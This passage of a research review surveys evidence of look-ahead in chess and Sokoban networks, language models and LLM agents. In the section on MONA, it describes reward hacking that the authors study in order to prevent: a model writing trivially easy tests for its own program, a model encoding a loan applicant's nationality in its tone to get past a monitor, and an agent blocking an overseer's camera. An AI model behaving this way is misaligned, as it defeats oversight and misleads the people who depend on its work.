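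The maze of six boxes is evidence against the view that copying explains all planning. The players had no custom to follow when choosing which keys to press, and they accepted the loss of 20 much more often when they had a move left to win 140. The errand planners also had to plan a day that they could not have copied. But the maze required only a few moves, and the errands covered a single imaginary day, so neither is a good test of how people plan for next week or next year.

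## Tests of look-ahead in trained networks and language-model agents

Unlike researchers who study mice or ravens, those who study trained networks can record every number a network computes on the way to a decision, change any of them, and run the same decision again. They can therefore look for signs of the later move at the moment the agent takes the unrewarded step.

### Reading a future move, then changing it

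The usual method starts with training a probe, a small program that predicts something from the network's internal activity, such as the move the network will make two turns later. If the probe predicts accurately on positions it wasn't trained on, the activity contains information about that move.

A probe's success does not prove that the network uses the information. If an agent leaves for the canteen every day out of habit and always eats there, a probe could predict the meal from the agent's activity at home simply because leaving and eating go together. A powerful probe might also compute the answer from a description of the board. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on the raw board or on a network with random weights. If it does much worse there, the network's training must have made the information easier to read.

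The second step is an intervention, in which researchers change the activity that seems to represent the future move, leave everything else alone, and check whether the present move changes. In activation patching, for instance, they replace that activity with activity copied from a run on a slightly different position. If the present move changes as expected, and similar changes elsewhere have much less effect, the information about the future helps cause the choice.

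Even then, the network may not have compared several futures or assigned a value to any of them. Activity that represents the meal could trigger the first walk without the network comparing the meal with the snack.

### Sacrifices in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero on positions where a player can sacrifice a piece to gain something more valuable later. The program normally combines a network with a tree search, but they switched the search off and used only the network, which processes a position once and gives a probability for every legal move. Any look-ahead had to happen within that single pass. The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers knew where to look for a future move.

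In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, then gives checkmate with a rook. They count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a much smaller network did not. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often because it captured a sacrificed piece.

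A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. For the interventions, the researchers added, removed or moved one piece in each position so that the best move changed for a subtle reason. They then copied activity from the network's run on the altered position into its run on the original, one square at a time. At the square where the third move would land, the average effect was equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. At the most sensitive unrelated square, it was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

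They also found a connection that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the strength of this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower.

Most of these effects were stronger when the opponent recaptured on the same square, so the best evidence of look-ahead comes from positions where the first move often gives up material. Because the puzzles were unusually hard and the network had solved all of them, the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play.

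Sacrificing a knight also has no penalty of its own in Leela's training, which rewards only the result of the game. The network learned by imitating the choices of a tree search that had already looked ahead. It could have learned those choices as a large collection of habits, and the interventions are the main reason to think it learned more than that.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they were only somewhat better than on a random network. The results also depended heavily on the type of position. The connection that mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the same square was much less important in other positions.

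Cruz's results show why both probing and patching are necessary. Cruz could decode the opponent's replies from the network's activity using probes, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect on the network's choice. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it represents more than one possible future.

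### Sacrifices the network finds but does not play

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) took puzzles that the same network gets wrong and worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In what they call "forgotten puzzles", the network would choose the correct move if it stopped at a middle layer, but its final move is wrong.

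They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles of this kind. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate.

The network's lookahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. A probe read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and interventions on the future squares had similar but smaller effects. The network has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose.

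Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a preference for safe play in the later layers. To test this, they changed the activity in one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

This is good evidence that caution affects the network's choice of move. It is weaker evidence that the change let the network play an answer it had already found, because with the change the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Bold moves are right more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so a general push towards bold play would raise the score even if the network had not already found the answers.

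The training objective does not seem to be the problem. The researchers ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training data, and it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The network would therefore have learned to prefer the sacrifice if these positions had come up in training. They were probably too rare to outweigh a general preference for cautious moves, which works well in most games.

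An agent that refuses a step that involves a loss may still have represented what the step leads to. The players whom Huys and colleagues tested seemed to stop planning ahead when they reached a large loss, but Leela's network continues past the loss and still chooses the safe move. Someone who saw only the moves could not distinguish the two.

### Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with a reward of −0.1 for every step, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking it off again, and 10 for finishing the level. An agent that places four boxes in 30 steps gets −3 + 4 + 10 = 11. Most steps have a small negative reward, and an agent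 that takes an early reward of 1 can miss the final 10 if that push makes the level unsolvable.

The agent in these studies is a recurrent network, which carries activity over from one step to the next. It processes each position three times before it acts. It learned by trial and error, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, which direction a box would next leave it and which side the agent would next enter it from. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity at that square than when given the raw board. Across the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

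When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, these routes became more accurate, although nothing on the board had changed. A fixed response to the position would not improve with waiting, so this suggests that the network was still computing its plan.

For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed towards the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route.

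| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Same, with random changes | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The levels were simple, and the researchers kept marking the short route as unused at every step, so the agent did not have to maintain the altered plan itself. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Changing the activity that the probe read altered a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. Because some pushes would have ruined the level, they also counted a case as a success if any of the three other directions worked, which raised the figure to 82.5%. Similar changes to the agent's own route worked in only 7.1%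 of cases, or 20.7% by the looser measure.

When Bush and colleagues stopped interfering after imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, as a replanning agent would. They also give examples of the agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear. These examples are the closest these studies come to testing opportunism, although a gap in a wall only offers a new way to reach the same goal.

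### How the Sokoban network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism. They found 59 "path channels", parts of the network's memory that store future movements. For example, strong activity at a square in a "right" channel means that a box reaching that square will go right.

The network builds routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Its learned weights extend each route one square at a time, so they contain part of a model of what each push does. A wall or other obstacle adds negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps. Another route can then replace it. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

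To check whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased the information these channels carried from one step to the next. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. After the researchers strengthened the weights that extend routes, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

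This is the most detailed evidence of foresight in any of these networks because it includes the steps that form the plan. It does not show that the network adds up rewards as ME did. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare the values of several plans. The later work found competition between routes, but a route could win even if the network never estimated its total reward.

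The network may therefore be closer to a planner whose only goal is to get boxes onto targets. This is hard to test in Sokoban because almost all the rewards come from the boxes. A level with a small reward unrelated to any box would be a better test.

### Losing points to gain time

The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which loses 0.1 reward per step and makes no progress on the puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them beginning within the first five steps, and found that the agent was using the time to improve its plan.

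On hard levels, the agent's plan was less accurate at the start of a cycle than at comparable moments elsewhere, and the plan improved about 60% faster during the cycle. Making the agent wait for six steps at the beginning removed about three-quarters of the early cycles. New agents trained with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty than walking replaced much of their circling with standing still.

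Waiting also made the agent less greedy. On levels that it solved only with extra time, the agent without that time pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. It earned 1 point for the box but often lost the chance to earn 10 for finishing the level. Six steps of pacing reduce the reward by 0.6, so pacing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by 6 percentage points. The threshold is lower if we count the penalties for wandering around an unsolvable level.

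The agent gives up a small reward to plan better, but it does not necessarily foresee the benefit. Training would have strengthened pacing in positions where it tended to lead to higher total reward. Pacing may therefore be a learned habit that gives the network time for foresight.

### Words prepared in advance

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. A 2023 study by Pal and colleagues, cited by Jenner and colleagues, found that a model's activity at one point in a text partly predicts later words. The study did not focus on whether the model's information about later words influences its choice of the current one. A model may represent an upcoming word only because the text so far makes that word likely.

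*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. Before the model had written any of the second line, it already showed internal activity for a possible final word of that line. Suppressing this activity led the model to end the line with a different word, and adding activity for another word could make it write a line that led up to that word.

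This is evidence of preparation, but over only one line and in a model from 2024. None of the words leading up to the rhyme involved a loss, so it does not test whether a language model would accept one for a later gain. A model may also have an answer internally and not use it. Sandmann and colleagues cite work on language models in which middle layers contain the correct answer, but misleading examples in the prompt lead later layers to override it.

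### First choices that look better than they are

Behavioural tests can check whether a model will risk immediate reward for a later gain. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 models choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Trying a new option may earn less now, but the information can improve every later choice. The models often settled on the best of the few options they had tried and left others untested. They could describe a sensible method and then take the greedy option. Further training on their own reasoning made them explore more.

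Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, designed choices that look good at first but turn out badly. Their agents answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts. Suppose the question is which river runs through a writer's birthplace. The link from the writer to "books about rivers" looks relevant but doesn't lead to the answer. The agent can get there through "place of birth", even though that link doesn't mention rivers.

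To find such traps, the researchers scored every possible first move in two ways. The first score was the one an agent would see if it judged only that move. The second measured whether the correct answer could still be reached and, if so, how long the shortest path to it was. A move counted as a trap if it was near the top on the first score but led to a much worse position than some other available move. Every question also had at least one first move that was not a trap and led to the answer.

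The researchers compared four ways of choosing moves. The first took the move with the best immediate score. The second, beam search, kept the eight best partial paths but still ranked them by their scores so far. The third looked two moves ahead. The fourth was FLARE, the researchers' own planner. It simulated paths of up to three moves, used the results to revise its estimate of each first move, carried out one move and planned again.

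| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two actions ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Keeping more paths in beam search made the first choice worse, because the search still favoured paths that looked good early on. The first choice mattered a great deal. All the methods performed equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct move, and all failed when forced to start with a trap.

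Wang and colleagues used LLaMA 3.1 8B by default in these diagnostic tests, but they also tested LLaMA 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. On the hardest question set, in one of two agent frameworks, GPT-4o answered 58.2% of questions correctly when it chose by immediate score and 73.6% with FLARE. The much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from 46.9% to 58.1% with FLARE, almost matching GPT-4o without planning.

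Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not planning, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They define the reasoning agent as one that takes the move with the highest immediate score, and their traps are moves that score highly by that measure. The trap rates therefore measure how a greedy selection rule performs, not what a language model would do if it could think through the consequences before choosing.

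Besides changing the horizon, FLARE uses a language model to compare whole paths, whereas the simpler methods add up scores for single steps. Some of its advantage may therefore come from better judgement of the paths.

The researchers also tested agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household where some plausible actions make the task impossible. A GPT-4o-mini agent that chose actions step by step succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A similar tree search that committed to its whole plan reached 73.5%, which suggests that replanning helped. But a policy trained with reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting reached 77.4% without an explicit search. In ALFWorld, training can apparently provide much of the planner's benefit.

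Wang and colleagues also proved that a fixed horizon never removes the problem completely. For an agent that looks k actions ahead in a task of H steps, with rewards of at most R, they constructed worlds in which it loses at least

R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

compared with the best plan, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 13 steps, rewards of up to 10 and a horizon of three, the loss is 10 × 3 = 30. The construction puts each reward one step beyond the horizon and makes the agent break ties in favour of the wrong action, so it describes the worst case.

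The Gemma, LLaMA and GPT-4o models in these two studies all date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how far ahead late-2026 models look when they are free to reason.

### Training on one step of reward or on many

All the tests so far examine agents after training. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead varied how many steps of later reward could affect what an agent learned. This optimization horizon determines which consequences can strengthen an action during training. It differs from a planning horizon, which is how far ahead the agent looks when it chooses an action.

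Their aim was to prevent a kind of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers don't want, by a strategy that takes several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges the action at step t by

r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

and so strengthens actions that lead to later rewards. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, judges it by

r_t^I + r_t^A,

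where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, without seeing what it actually leads to.

In the canteen example, an overseer's approval can make up for the agent's lack of foresight. An overseer who knows about the canteen can give the first walk an approval of 9, the value of the halfway point. Adding the walk's own reward of −1 gives a total of 8, compared with 3 for the snack, so the agent learns to set out. It learns this even though the reward for the meal never affected its training on the first step. Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping.

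The agent is also limited by what the overseer knows. If the overseer has never heard of the canteen, the agent won't learn to go there. Farquhar and colleagues accept this as a likely drawback of the method. Their example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary training in three tasks. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, earning more reward the more of its own tests the program passed. It was also rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests that even a bad program could pass. It earned high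 rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards in training but wrote better programs.

In the second task, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and decided accordingly. Switching the nationalities greatly reduced this model's score but did not change the score of the model trained with MONA.

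In these two tasks, both methods gave the same rewards for the same actions and differed only in whether the reward for the second step affected training on the first. The easy tests and the coded summaries appeared only when it did, so the later reward must have caused them. Few other experiments identify the origin of a preparatory step so clearly.

The model may write an easy test because it anticipates that its program will pass, or because of a habit that the later reward strengthened. These results do not distinguish between the two explanations, since the training algorithm passes credit back from the second step in either case. Distinguishing them would take probes and interventions like those researchers used on the chess and Sokoban networks.

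The third task allowed a direct comparison of horizons. An agent in a grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the task when it detected a box in the hole. The agent could get both boxes into the hole if it first used one to block the camera. Blocking the camera earned no points itself, but even a detour of 20 extra steps would lose the agent only 0.2 points, while the second box would earn it 1.

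With an optimization horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the approval, which meant the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task well but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

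The approval has to be a forecast rather than an observed outcome. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based it on the outcome when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. The model again learned to signal nationality, because the approval now included the consequences that the short horizon was supposed to exclude. In another run, they accidentally reversed the monitor's score, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed. The approval therefore can't have supplied much foresight in that task, and the short horizon must explain most of the difference.

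MONA also does not prevent shortcuts within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A model that already learned to plan in earlier training may also keep planning, since MONA removes only the incentive to plan that further training would give.

### Spending before earning

Running a business requires longer preparation than any of these tasks. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in 2025, a language-model agent manages a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a daily fee, and has to order stock before it can sell anything. In the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with about $2,200 on average, but its worst run ended below $500. Agents in failed runs misread delivery dates or forgot orders. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in a second version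 that lasts a simulated year. These scores predate the models of late 2026.

A profit shows that the agent kept up a useful sequence of actions for a long time, but it is weaker evidence that the agent bought stock because it predicted later sales. Language models' training text contains many descriptions of shops that order goods, sell them and order more, so an agent could make money by following that routine without predicting sales.

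An experimenter could test whether an agent orders stock for the sake of later sales or just follows a routine by announcing that the machine will close before the next delivery arrives. The first kind of agent should stop ordering, while the second would keep buying goods it can never sell. The test would need many such changes, including some that rarely come up in real businesses, because an agent may also have learned "stop buying before you close" as a routine.
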